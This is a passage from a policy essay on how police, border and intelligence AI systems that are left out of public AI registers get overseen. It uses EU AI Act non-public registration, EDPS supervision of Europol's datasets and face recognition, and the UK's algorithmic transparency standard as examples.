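# Who oversees AI used by police, border and intelligence agencies that public registers leave out

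## What public AI registers do and what an exemption removes

A public AI register is a published list of the algorithms and AI systems that public bodies use. In the United States it is called an inventory. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first in 2020, and national governments followed. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa names the Netherlands, the UK, Norway and France among those with an official list. Canada and the United States also have one. Most of these governments exempt their intelligence services, armed forces and much of their policing and border control.

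The exempt agencies can watch, search and detain people, so the exemptions cover some of the uses of AI that matter most to the people subject to them. Other institutions supervise these agencies out of public view, including courts that sit in secret, intelligence review bodies, data protection authorities and auditors. Judging how well they do this requires understanding what a register gives the public.

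### What an entry contains

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by face or fingerprint, in its *AI Use Case Inventory*. The entry includes the problem the app is meant to solve, its outputs, the date officers began using it (20 May 2025), the supplier of its matching technology (NEC) and the fact that it handles personal data. DHS lists the app as deployed but marks its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and appeal process as "in progress".

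Other governments ask for more or less than this. The UK chose detail over numbers. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 published UK records. Each has more than 70 fields, many of them a paragraph long, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) lists the key details in the register's first version as each system's purpose, its intended or current use, and whether officials or a vendor built it.

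*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register had fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible. But only the US inventory had a field for appeals, only the Dutch and US registers had one for risks, and only the French and US registers had one for outside evaluation.

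Agencies do not always fill in the fields a register provides. Das and Guha found that agencies completed the available fields in the US inventory 54.9% of the time on average. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, followed the same inventory as it grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. They cite the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, which found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed. Entries can also become less complete over time. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs to its Care Assessment Needs Score. A year later it left the same questions blank.

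So an exempt agency escapes a fairly patchy instrument. Any fair comparison with confidential review has to use registers as they are, gaps included.

### Who uses the entries

GPAI's researchers interviewed people who build and use registers in Chile, the EU and the UK, and found four groups of users: officials looking for ideas, academics, journalists and university teachers. People subject to the algorithms were not among them. One academic thought that ordinary citizens had no real access to the EU repository except through a civil society organisation. GPAI found little evidence of who reads the UK records.

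Affected people mostly benefit from registers indirectly. Langevin (2025), in *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*, imagines a veteran whose benefit payment stops because a fraud model wrongly flags a change of bank details. The model is real, and the public knows of it because the Department of Veterans Affairs listed it in the inventory. Few veterans would browse the inventory, but a lawyer or veterans' group might, and could then file an information request or a complaint about a system by name. One of the people behind the Chilean register similarly told GPAI that the register was valuable as a starting point.

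Journalists and analysts examined the DHS inventory of January 2026 soon after its release. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) counts more than 200 AI uses in it. Mobile Fortify was among the new entries, but the news site 404 Media had already reported on the app, as FedScoop noted, and Democratic lawmakers were pressing for limits on its misuse. The inventory gave them official confirmation and some detail, which was useful, but much less so than revealing the app would have been.

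Public registers let researchers compare AI uses from year to year. Das and colleagues matched entries across releases and found that 44 of the 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 fell outside the top risk category in 2025. For most of these changes, agencies gave either no reason or a stock sentence. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) argues that what matters is how an agency uses a system, and calls the inventory "severely lacking" on that point.

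The best example of how public descriptions of government systems can help courts comes from outside AI registers. The US Privacy Act requires agencies to publish a notice for each system from which they retrieve records by a person's name or other identifier, listing whom the records cover and how the agency may use them. In July 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three individuals sued DHS. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) draws heavily on the department's own 2012 notice for the Automated Targeting System, a border-screening database, and on its published privacy assessments, which describe a face recognition search across the system's records. The notice allows records on nine categories of people, such as travellers, crew members and importers. The plaintiffs' claims are still allegations, but a judge can compare the department's conduct with its published description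 of the system. An AI register entry could allow the same comparison, whereas plaintiffs challenging a secret system have no official description to quote.

### Four forms of exemption

The broadest exemption covers a whole organisation. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) excludes every body that is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. No one has to justify leaving out each system, so the register omits harmless office software as well as the tools that pick out people for surveillance.

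Another approach exempts a type of system, whoever runs it. The United States exempts "national security systems", meaning government information systems for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. Agencies such as the FBI do both ordinary law enforcement and national security work, so where they draw the line between the two affects which of their systems are exempt. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, written while the Biden administration was drafting its rules for such systems, warned that the definition was unclear in practice and might cover systems ranging from military targeting to immigration enforcement.

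An exemption can also apply to single fields. A British department may publish a record with "EXEMPT: National security" in place of an answer. Under the policy, officials can decide what to leave out by imagining a freedom of information request for the full record and omitting whatever they would redact. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish no record. The Government expects that to be rare.

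Some fields in the US inventory also apply only to systems with certain classifications. In 2024 the Justice Department classified LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial system it uses, as rights-impacting but left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 it described the system's outputs in identical words but moved it out of the high-impact category, so the question no longer applied. Das and colleagues found that the department justified all 32 of its entries of this kind with the same sentence.

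Finally, an agency may have to list a system in a register that only certain authorities can see, such as the EU's non-public register for law enforcement, migration and border control. Just Security's article proposed a similar arrangement for the United States. Agencies would submit inventories of their national security systems and explain why each one was designated as such, and other parts of government would check the designations.

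These forms give outsiders very different amounts of information. A blacked-out field shows that something was withheld, and anyone can ask about it. When a government exempts a type of system, outsiders cannot tell from an agency's published list whether the agency has any such systems, or how many.

### What goes missing and who might supply it

Publication does at least four jobs, and in principle some confidential body could take over each of them.

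| What publication provides | Who might provide it instead | Where the substitute falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system exists | Secret courts, parliamentary committees and review agencies, if they publish findings | Usually arrives after the agency has begun to use the system |
| A complete list | Audit offices, inspectors general, the readers of a non-public register | The agency draws up the list, and no outsider can point to an omission |
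| Testing by outsiders | Review agencies, data protection authorities and audit offices with technical staff | Few testers, and rarely a second team to repeat the work |
| A route to complain | Data protection authorities, inspectors general, courts | The person must first suspect that something happened |

The powers of these bodies differ considerably. A secret court such as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can refuse permission before surveillance starts. An inspector general, an official with statutory independence inside a department, audits what the department has already done and reports to its head and to the legislature. Audit offices are good at checking whether a list is complete, but they do not normally award remedies.

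Notice is perhaps the easiest of the four to restore in part. US officials must review significant opinions of the surveillance court for declassification, and the released versions typically describe how a surveillance programme works and where the agency broke the rules. Just Security's article presents these releases as a model for AI. The route to complain is much harder to restore, because people seldom learn that they are under national security surveillance, and a complaints office can do little for those who don't know.

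### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways a legislature can supervise agencies far larger than itself, which they called "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) quotes their definition of police patrol oversight, in which Congress "examines a sample of executive agency activities" on its own initiative to find violations and discourage others. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking its mandate, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

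McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress leaned towards alarms. One can see why: patrols cost members time and energy, while alarms leave much of the searching to people who already have a grievance. (Joel Aberbach, whose data Johnson also reports, found patrols ahead in later Congresses, at least in the domestic policy areas he studied.)

A public register shows outsiders where to look for problems so they can raise the alarm, though it detects nothing itself. Without one, the alarm has to come from someone who already knows where to look. Grossman and Simon (2008) argue in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* that intelligence has very few such people. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that intelligence is a "black box" without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of the government. He contrasted this with Walter Reed,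 the military hospital whose failings Congress learned about from Washington Post reporters rather than the Pentagon.

Some secret government activities still come to light, but usually late and through leaks. In 2005 The New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency was monitoring international calls and emails without warrants. Two decades earlier, White House staff denied to the leaders of both intelligence committees that they were running a secret operation to support Nicaraguan rebels, until a Middle Eastern newspaper exposed them. Oversight systems can't rely on leaks, because leakers risk their careers or worse.

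That leaves most of the oversight to patrols. A reviewer with a security clearance can read files that no journalist would get even from a fairly open agency. Grossman and Simon also think that the chance to shame officials privately in a closed hearing is a powerful deterrent. But patrols depend on the agency for information about what to inspect. Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate committee, wrote in a 1992 article that she and her colleagues were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". The Federation of American Scientists quoted the article at length in *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013). About a dozen full-time budget staff, across both chambers, were reviewing the work of tens of thousands of people. Former senator Mike DeWine complained that intelligence officials answered questions only if a senator knew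 the right ones to ask.

The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* raises the problem that inspectors general do not fit neatly into either "patrol" or "alarm" oversight. They patrol by choosing their own audits, but they also respond to alarms when agency staff bring them complaints.

### How to compare one case with another

A French surveillance commission and a New Zealand inspector-general work under different laws, and comparing them only makes sense with the same questions for each case:

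- What failed? Staff may have broken a legal limit, or nobody may have built the safeguard that the law assumed.
- Who found it? The agency may have owned up (a self-report), an overseer may have come across it in an inspection, or the news may have come out through a leak or litigation.
- How long was the detection lag, the time from the start of the failure to the day an outside overseer learned of it?
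- What did the agency correct, and did anyone check?
- What did the public get to read, and when?

The lag between a breach and its disclosure can hide two different problems, slow detection and slow reporting. Suppose a system starts keeping data beyond the legal limit in March 2019, engineers notice in March 2021, and the agency tells its overseer in March 2023. The agency was unaware of the breach for the first two years of the four-year lag and knew but did not report it for the last two. Calling the case a self-report is accurate, but it makes the agency look more forthcoming than it was.

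Some of the best-documented failures involve databases and search tools that don't use AI. These cases are still good evidence about the oversight of AI when the weakness was in supervision, such as a missing log, an incomplete list or a late report. They don't show how often a face recognition model picks the wrong person.

All such evidence has a selection problem, because only disclosed failures can be studied. Outsiders cannot tell whether ten published failures are ten out of eleven or ten out of a thousand, so no overall detection rate exists for any of these overseers. The known cases probably also make detection look faster than it is, since the failures that take longest to find may still be undiscovered. Comparisons between countries can mislead too, because an agency whose overseer publishes its findings looks worse than one whose overseer publishes nothing. The cases can still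 show how a particular failure got past a particular overseer.

### What a sample can and cannot find

A little arithmetic makes the limits of a patrol clearer. Suppose that reviewers check a random 5% of an agency's records, and that they recognise a fault whenever they see one. Each faulty record then has a 95% chance of escaping. If 20 records are faulty, the chance that all of them escape is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of seeing at least one is

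1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If only one record is faulty, reviewers have only a 5% chance of seeing it. If that record stays on file and they draw a fresh 5% sample every year, it takes 14 years before they are more likely than not to have seen it. If reviewers recognise a fault only half the time when they see one, the 64% chance of finding a fault falls to about 40%.

More staff would help with all of this. If reviewers checked a 20% sample and spotted every faulty record in it, they would catch at least one of the 20 faulty records about 99% of the time, and the faulty record when there was only one 20% of the time.

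Reviewers have no chance of finding a system that is missing from their list, even if they check every record on it. The official count of searches missed an FBI search tool for much the same reason. To find such a system, an overseer needs an insider to report it or has to compare the agency's list with records the agency made for another purpose, such as contracts, budgets or server logs.

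## The EU's non-public register and the supervision of Europol

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires police forces and border agencies to register their high-risk AI systems in a non-public section of an EU database. The register is too new for anyone to have found problems through it. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that will enforce the Act within EU bodies, has supervised the EU's police agency, Europol, for years. Its record with Europol is the best available guide to how such an authority performs.

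### Who must register what

A system usually counts as high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes biometrics (such as identifying people at a distance from video), law enforcement (such as estimating the risk that someone will offend), and migration, asylum and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 49*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, sets out who must register AI systems. The provider, meaning the body that develops or sells the system, registers itself and the system before putting it on the market or into service. A public authority that wants to use the system (the deployer) then registers itself, selects the system in the database and records its use. Providers must also register if they conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not in fact high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task.

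Article 71 of the EU AI Act puts the Commission in charge of the database. According to *Recital 131* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the public part should be free, searchable and machine-readable. Police, migration and border systems must also be registered, but their entries go into a "secure non-public section" and contain less information.

### One police system, two entries

StillMatch is a hypothetical tool, sold by a German company, that a regional police force uses to compare faces in CCTV stills with custody photographs. *Annex II*, published by Statewatch, a civil liberties group that monitors European policing, reproduces the Act's list of fields and marks those that don't apply to police and border systems. The table applies that list to StillMatch, first as an ordinary public entry and then as the Act treats it.

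| Field | As a public entry | As a non-public entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and contacts | Example Vision GmbH, Munich | Same |
| Trade name | StillMatch 4 | Same |
| Intended purpose | Suggests custody photographs that resemble a face in a CCTV still | Same |
| Data used and operating logic | Converts each face to numbers and ranks the 20 closest photographs | Missing |
| Status | In service | Same |
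| Certificate from an outside assessor, if any | Number, expiry date and scanned copy | Missing |
| Countries | Germany, Belgium | Same |
| EU declaration of conformity | Copy attached | Missing |
| Instructions for use | Manual attached | Missing |
| Link to more information (optional) | Company web page | Missing |
| Deployer and contacts | A regional police force | Same |
| Link to the provider's entry | Given | Same |
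| Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | More false matches for young women; two officers check each result | Missing |
| Summary of the data protection impact assessment | Custody photographs include people whom courts later acquitted | Missing |

Some rows combine several fields, but as the Act counts them, the police entry keeps ten of the eighteen fields. An official reading the entry would know who sold StillMatch, who uses it and for what purpose, but not what data it takes in, whether anyone outside the company certified it, or whom the police thought it might harm.

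Entries for systems that a provider has declared not to be high-risk contain even less information. The public register requires the provider to name the legal condition it relies on, but the non-public one requires no reason, so the entries don't help officials decide which systems to examine more closely. Officials can ask the provider for its written assessment, but only for one system at a time.

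The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, further trimmed these opt-out entries by deleting the summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries where the system is in use. Police entries had never included the grounds, so they lost only the list of countries. Article 49 still requires police providers to fill in the countries field, which no longer exists.

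### Who can read the entries

Only the Commission and the national authorities described in Article 74(8) of the Act can open the non-public section. Each country must assign supervision of police and border AI to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The Act calls the chosen body a market surveillance authority, a term from product safety law. Each authority sees only its own country's section, so if the Belgian authority has doubts about StillMatch, its German counterpart won't find out from the register.

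Article 74(9) makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the market surveillance authority for EU bodies such as Europol. But Article 49 gives only the Commission and the authorities in Article 74(8) access to the non-public section. Read literally, this excludes the EDPS from the section where Europol's entries belong. The omission is probably a drafting error, because the Act's article on confidential documents names both kinds of authority. The legislators did not correct it when they amended the Act in 2026, but the EDPS can still demand the information from Europol directly.

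Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can't open the non-public section either. Article 77 lets them request documents about a particular system. Under the original text, they could make the request themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, they must ask that authority, which has to obtain the documents "without undue delay" from the provider or deployer where necessary. They keep any direct powers that other laws give them. Their main difficulty, which predates the Omnibus, is that they must know a system exists before they can request its documents, and they can't look it up in the non-public section.

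The Omnibus also divided the supervision of some tools. The Commission's AI Office now usually supervises a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose AI model, while the national authority still supervises a police force that buys the system. A complaint about a police chatbot could therefore involve two regulators. The AI Office has no exclusive powers over systems that police or border agencies provide themselves.

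### National security and defence

Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act, whatever kind of body uses them. Their users do not have to register them, and no market surveillance authority supervises their use under the Act. The secret detection algorithms run by France's intelligence services are an example.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption for police forces that also do counter-terrorism work. A force that uses StillMatch only to protect national security doesn't have to register it, but if detectives also use the software on burglaries, that use comes under the Act. The force itself first decides whether it is exempt, and if it doesn't register the system, an official reading the register has no entry to question. The American exemption for national security systems has the same weakness.

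### When registration starts

The Omnibus postponed most duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it is less clear that it postponed registration. The delay covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter, while the registration duty in Article 49 falls under Section 5, which the amendment doesn't mention. Read literally, the duty has applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes a listed system "high-risk" is in Section 1, and the articles requiring providers and deployers to comply with the registration duty are in Section 3. Until those provisions apply, it is hard to say which systems anyone has to register, so December 2027 is the more workable reading.

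For systems already in service by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change triggers the duties earlier. This grace period applies to the model rather than to each copy. If one police force starts using StillMatch in November 2027, another could install the same version in 2029 and still wait until August 2030 to register it. For more than three years, the non-public section may therefore omit most of the tools that European police already use.

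### The case for secrecy

Europol has cited security as a reason to keep such information from the public. It told Computer Weekly, for an investigation based on internal documents called *Hungry for data*, that criminals could benefit from the details in a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how a system might harm people through their data. This is plausible for some details. A smuggler could take advantage of knowing that a border camera performs badly in poor light, and a complete list of police tools across 27 countries would show which forces have no face recognition.

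Agencies can also use the argument for secrecy to withhold too much. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, repeatedly questioned Europol's refusals to release AI documents. In preliminary findings, the Ombudsman noted that Europol had not explained specifically how disclosure would endanger its operations. By contrast, the US government names the supplier of Mobile Fortify's matching technology in a public inventory.

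To me, the weakest part of the scheme seems to be that the regulator's copy has eight fewer fields than the public's. Even a convincing case for secrecy doesn't explain the difference. A shorter entry does less damage if someone hacks the database, and the regulator can always request the full file. But a regulator with hundreds of entries and a small staff needs a way to choose which files to request, and a summary of the expected harms would be the obvious one.

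In *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), Statewatch also counts the AI Omnibus among several "simplification" laws that it believes are designed to let the Commission weaken minimum standards. The delay is a stronger ground for complaint than the content of police entries, which the Omnibus changed very little.

### Europol's large datasets

Europol collects and analyses data that national police forces send it. It may keep information on people only if they fit a legal category, such as suspect or victim. Sorting people this way is much harder with the contents of a seized server than with a short list of names. Riehle (2022), in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*, describes how Europol did not sort some datasets because of their size. Although the case concerned databases rather than AI systems, it tests whether the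 same supervisor, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), can find a breach and enforce a limit. Europol also later wanted to use AI on data of this kind.

According to the EDPS (2022), it opened its inquiry into Europol in April 2019 and admonished the agency in September 2020 for continuing to store large volumes of unsorted data. Europol took some of the measures the EDPS had asked for, but not all, and on 3 January 2022 the EDPS ordered it to delete data on people with no established link to crime. The order gave Europol six months to sort any new data it received and a year to deal with the data it already held. Privacy-Web reported that The Guardian put this existing data at four petabytes or more (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

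The EDPS took over the supervision of Europol in May 2017, about two years before the inquiry opened. Europol seems to have begun storing such data considerably earlier. apd.cat's *Europol created the CFN in 2012 and accumulated at least 2 petabytes* (2026) summarises a later investigation by journalists into the Computer Forensic Network, a separate Europol system for forensic work. Europol set it up in 2012 and made it the main tool for processing information after the Paris attacks of 2015. In 2019 Daniel Drewer, the agency's own data protection officer, warned that up to 99% of the data might breach legal guarantees. If 2012 is the right starting point, the problem took about seven years to detect.

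Enforcement then took almost three more years, during which Europol held the data. The EDPS admonished Europol 17 months after opening its inquiry and issued the order 16 months later.

### The deletion order and the 2022 law

Europol said the order would affect its ability to analyse large and complex datasets for national police. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk "huge", as IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022) reported.

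In June 2022, before Europol's year to comply with the order had run out, the EU's legislators amended the Europol Regulation. Transitional rules in the amended version let the agency, under certain conditions, keep processing data it had already collected.

The EDPS went to court, arguing that the amendment undermined its independence and made its order ineffective. The Court of Justice finally rejected the case on 17 November 2026. *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson, 2026) explains that the judges held that the EDPS must show that a law directly affects its own legal position, as a private person or company must. They found that it had not, because formally it had lost none of its powers. *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (Baldari, 2026) reports that they reasoned that the EDPS is not a constitutional organ of the EU and has a limited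 mandate.

The finding stood, as no court ruled that Europol had been entitled to keep the data under the old rules, but the remedy did not remain in the form the EDPS had ordered. The judges did not decide whether the 2022 law is valid or whether Europol's continued processing respects fundamental rights. People whose data Europol holds might be able to raise those questions, but they would first have to learn that Europol has their data.

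Legislators are entitled to change a law they think hampers the police, and a regulator has no right to have the old one preserved. The transitional rules are harder to defend than the rest of the amendment because they applied retroactively to data that the EDPS had already told Europol to delete. An agency in Europol's position could reasonably conclude that keeping the data and lobbying for a new law works better than complying.

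### Machine learning on hacked messages

The EDPS intervened much sooner in Europol's first machine-learning project. Police operations in 2020 and 2021 dismantled three encrypted phone networks used by criminals, EncroChat, SkyECC and Anom. Europol passed the data between police forces and kept copies for its own analysts. The EncroChat data alone contained more than 60 million message exchanges, far too many to read. According to Computer Weekly, Europol planned seven machine-learning models that would run once over the whole set, so that its analysts had fewer messages to check.

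Europol has to consult the EDPS before it starts a new type of processing that poses particular risks to people's rights. Europol argued that machine learning was not a new type, but the EDPS opened the consultation anyway, and Europol had to hand over internal documents. Europol had abandoned the experiment by February 2021, according to Solomon, a Greek investigative outlet that worked on the same story. Police had only broken into EncroChat in 2020, so the EDPS probably detected the experiment within a year of its start.

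Ten EDPS inspectors visited Europol in September 2021. They found almost no records of how staff had monitored the training of the models. The development documents Europol had given the EDPS were all written after the work stopped, and they covered only part of what the developers had done. Nobody had considered the risks of bias or statistical error. Europol's analysts thought there was little danger of a model wrongly implicating someone.

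These findings were not overturned, and Europol never put the models into use. The EDPS had an easier task than with the large datasets. Europol had no legal mandate to develop and use AI in criminal investigations until the 2022 amendment, and the project was at such an early stage that stopping it caused little disruption. The inspection report is dated December 2022, 15 months after the visit, and the public waited over two more years for Computer Weekly and Solomon to publish their accounts.

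Europol's programme has since grown. An internal roadmap from 2023 listed 25 possible models, and in February 2025 its director, Catherine De Bolle, told lawmakers that the agency had sent the EDPS ten data protection impact assessments, seven of them updates. In May 2025 the EDPS published its *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2025).

The consultations change systems. In October 2023 Europol began using EU Cares, which downloads reports of child sexual abuse material from an American clearing house, checks them against Europol's records and forwards them to national police. By January 2025 it had sent out 780,000 referrals. The EDPS found that Europol had "failed to fully assess the risks" of automating this work and warned that inaccurate reports could have severe consequences for the people they implicated. Europol agreed to label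 doubtful data "unconfirmed", add alerts for anomalies and improve how it removes reports that the sender has withdrawn.

No one has published an error rate for them. The nearest figure comes from Germany's federal police, who receive reports directly from the same clearing house rather than through Europol. They found that 48.3% of 205,728 reports in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. This measures the quality of the incoming reports, not of Europol's software, but it shows how much a system that forwards them automatically has to filter out.

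Europol's other overseers have fewer means of scrutinising its AI. The agency's fundamental rights officer issues non-binding opinions, many of which include the same pasted statement that no tools exist for assessing AI against fundamental rights. A joint group of national and European parliamentarians asked for a detailed report on the AI programme and received four pages of general description.

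### Face recognition

In October 2024, Europol signed a contract with the Japanese company NEC for the face recognition system NeoFace Watch. In a consultation before the signing, the EDPS had warned of lower accuracy on children's faces and of inconsistent results if the old and new systems ran side by side. Europol excluded children under 12.

EDPS inspectors visited Europol on 2 and 3 July 2025 to examine face recognition and three other subjects. The EDPS's *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026) redacts the name of the face recognition product, but the description fits NeoFace Watch. The inspectors had several criticisms of the software and its records, but no particular criticism of the trained staff who review possible matches.

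Europol was running both systems in parallel. It still had many images to move to the newer one, and until it moved them, the older model was generating leads from images that failed the agency's current quality standards.

The new system also returned 50 candidates for every search. The EDPS had recommended a minimum matching score, a cap on the number of results, or both, but Europol had introduced neither. An analyst therefore gets 50 wrong matches if the person in the picture is not in the database, and 49 if the person appears there once. Good reviewers can discard the wrong matches, but each search still shows an investigator dozens of uninvolved people.

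The logs recorded neither the matching scores nor the order of the candidates, so no auditor could tell whether an analyst had picked the top-ranked face or the fortieth. By default they kept only the latest 250,000 entries instead of three years' worth. That would cover three years only if the system wrote fewer than about 230 entries a day. Europol also could not produce logs showing that it had deleted images once their retention period ended.

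The EDPS found these problems within nine months of the contract, which is fast compared with the case of the large datasets. But it had raised two of them before the inspection, and Europol had not fixed them. The inspection covered a wide range of Europol's work and produced 29 recommendations in all, which are not orders. The redacted summary became public in April 2026, nine months after the inspection.

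### Systems outside the official ones

In May 2026 Computer Weekly, Solomon and the German newsroom CORRECTIV published their investigation of the Computer Forensic Network and another Europol tool, which gathered information from the internet and was known inside the agency as the "Pressure Cooker". Europol had hidden the Pressure Cooker from its regulator until 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol shadow IT*. CORRECTIV's *They protect the law while breaking it* relies on leaked emails, internal documents and former insiders, some of whom thought the tool might still be in use.

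The allegations concern databases and a search tool, not AI models. The Computer Forensic Network held phone records, financial transactions, location data and identity documents, some of them belonging to people nobody had suspected of a crime. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reports that internal documents described poor logging of administrators' actions and weak password management. The EDPS had been monitoring the problem for years, but some major flaws remained in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over Shadow IT*.

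Europol rejects the allegations. It says it approached the EDPS about its systems on its own initiative and is moving to a new forensic environment with better safeguards. Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on unlawful Europol processing of personal data* reports that activists have asked the EDPS to ban the parallel systems. By November 2026 the EDPS had opened a new fact-finding investigation, which has not established any new violation so far.

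A non-public register would probably have done little about a tool like the Pressure Cooker, because the agency supplies the entries and staff who keep a system outside the official network are unlikely to register it. The EDPS also relies on what EU bodies report as it prepares for its AI Act role. It set up an AI unit in October 2024 and has published a first survey of the AI systems that EU bodies use or plan to use, but EU Law Live notes that participation was voluntary. The EDPS (2026) reports growing use of generative AI and heavier reliance on off-the-shelf tools.

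On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new Europol Regulation to speed up the exchange of police data and cut manual work. According to Statewatch, the proposal would let Europol collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether the data was relevant, which is close to what the EDPS ordered Europol to stop doing in 2022. Bellaert, a legal researcher at Ghent University, concludes in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (2026) that the proposal extends Europol's powers without closing the existing gaps in its accountability.

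## The UK transparency standard and police face matching

The British register has no non-public section. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a public body either publishes a record of a tool or omits it, and no regulator receives a list of the tools left out. Police forces may leave out everything they use. One of their tools, the face search on the Police National Database, produces many more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had test results pointing to this about 20 months before the data protection regulator heard of it.

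### Who has to publish

The government made the standard compulsory for central government in February 2024. A department must publish a record of any tool that deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions about people, from the pilot stage onwards. Law enforcement tools are not exempt as such. The UK Government's December 2024 policy gives as examples a tool that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee and one that helps customs officers decide whom to search. The Home Office and the Ministry of Defence were in the first group of departments to start.

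The standard is only a recommendation for police forces. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs it, said in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that this is because policing is "operationally independent" of the government. By then it had received two police records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley Police and one from West Midlands Police. In 2026, the filter on the register's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, still listed no other force. All chief constables have signed a separate covenant on AI, which DSIT says adopts many of the standard's features.

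Police could probably disclose more about their algorithms without much harm. For *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, Oswald, Chambers and colleagues interviewed people in policing and its technology suppliers while the government was piloting the standard. They concluded that police forces could achieve transparency and that it could earn them trust. Interviewees worried that the public would overestimate the dangers of an algorithm if nobody compared it with the methods it replaced.

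The intelligence agencies are outside the standard altogether. In MI5's case, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner supervises the use of data instead.

### The imagined request

Suppose the Home Office uses software to pick out lorries for inspection at a port. To decide what to publish about it, officials would consider what they would release in response to a freedom of information request. They would probably disclose the software's purpose, but might refuse to name the datasets because a smuggler could learn which paperwork to falsify. Under the policy, a broad description of the data is then preferable to a field marked exempt.

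The Home Office makes these decisions itself, including whether to publish a record at all. Officials with doubts can email the team that runs the standard, but the policy gives nobody the job of checking what they decide. The government enforces the standard mainly by controlling funding. A DSIT minister told Parliament in February 2026, in an answer published as *Government Departments* (2026), that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds for a tool within the standard's scope. This condition does little about software bought before 2024. The minister also said the government has no single mandated way of counting the AI tools in use, so DSIT cannot compare the published records with a complete list.

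Someone whose freedom of information request fails can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces both data protection and freedom of information law. In June 2026 it ruled on a request for the Home Office's evaluation of AI tools it had piloted on asylum applications. The decision, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), let the department withhold the evaluation under the exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence. The requester lost, but somebody outside the Home Office had considered its reasons. When officials only assume that a request would be refused, there is no refusal to appeal against, and if they therefore publish no record at all, no one knows there is anything to challenge.

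The register has nonetheless grown quickly. It held 59 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract's later count, *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, found 136 from 73 public bodies. DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions had the most, with six each. The Home Office and the Ministry of Defence both publish records but were not among the six leading bodies, so each had five at most. One Home Office record covers a tool that routes visa applications by complexity. Five is few for a department that runs the border, but outsiders can't tell whether it has few tools within the standard's scope, has exempted many or is late in publishing records.

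### How a face search works

The Police National Database pools records from every British police force. Since 2013 officers have been able to search it by face. They upload a still from CCTV, a phone or social media, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. A trained operator checks the suggested matches and passes any that seem right to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 searches a month.

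The police use Cognitec software, version 5.5, which dates from 2020. The company had reached version 5.9 by the time Biometric Update published *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The software scores each photograph on file by how closely it resembles the uploaded face. Police can set a threshold so only photographs scoring above it appear as candidates. A higher threshold removes wrong candidates but also some right ones.

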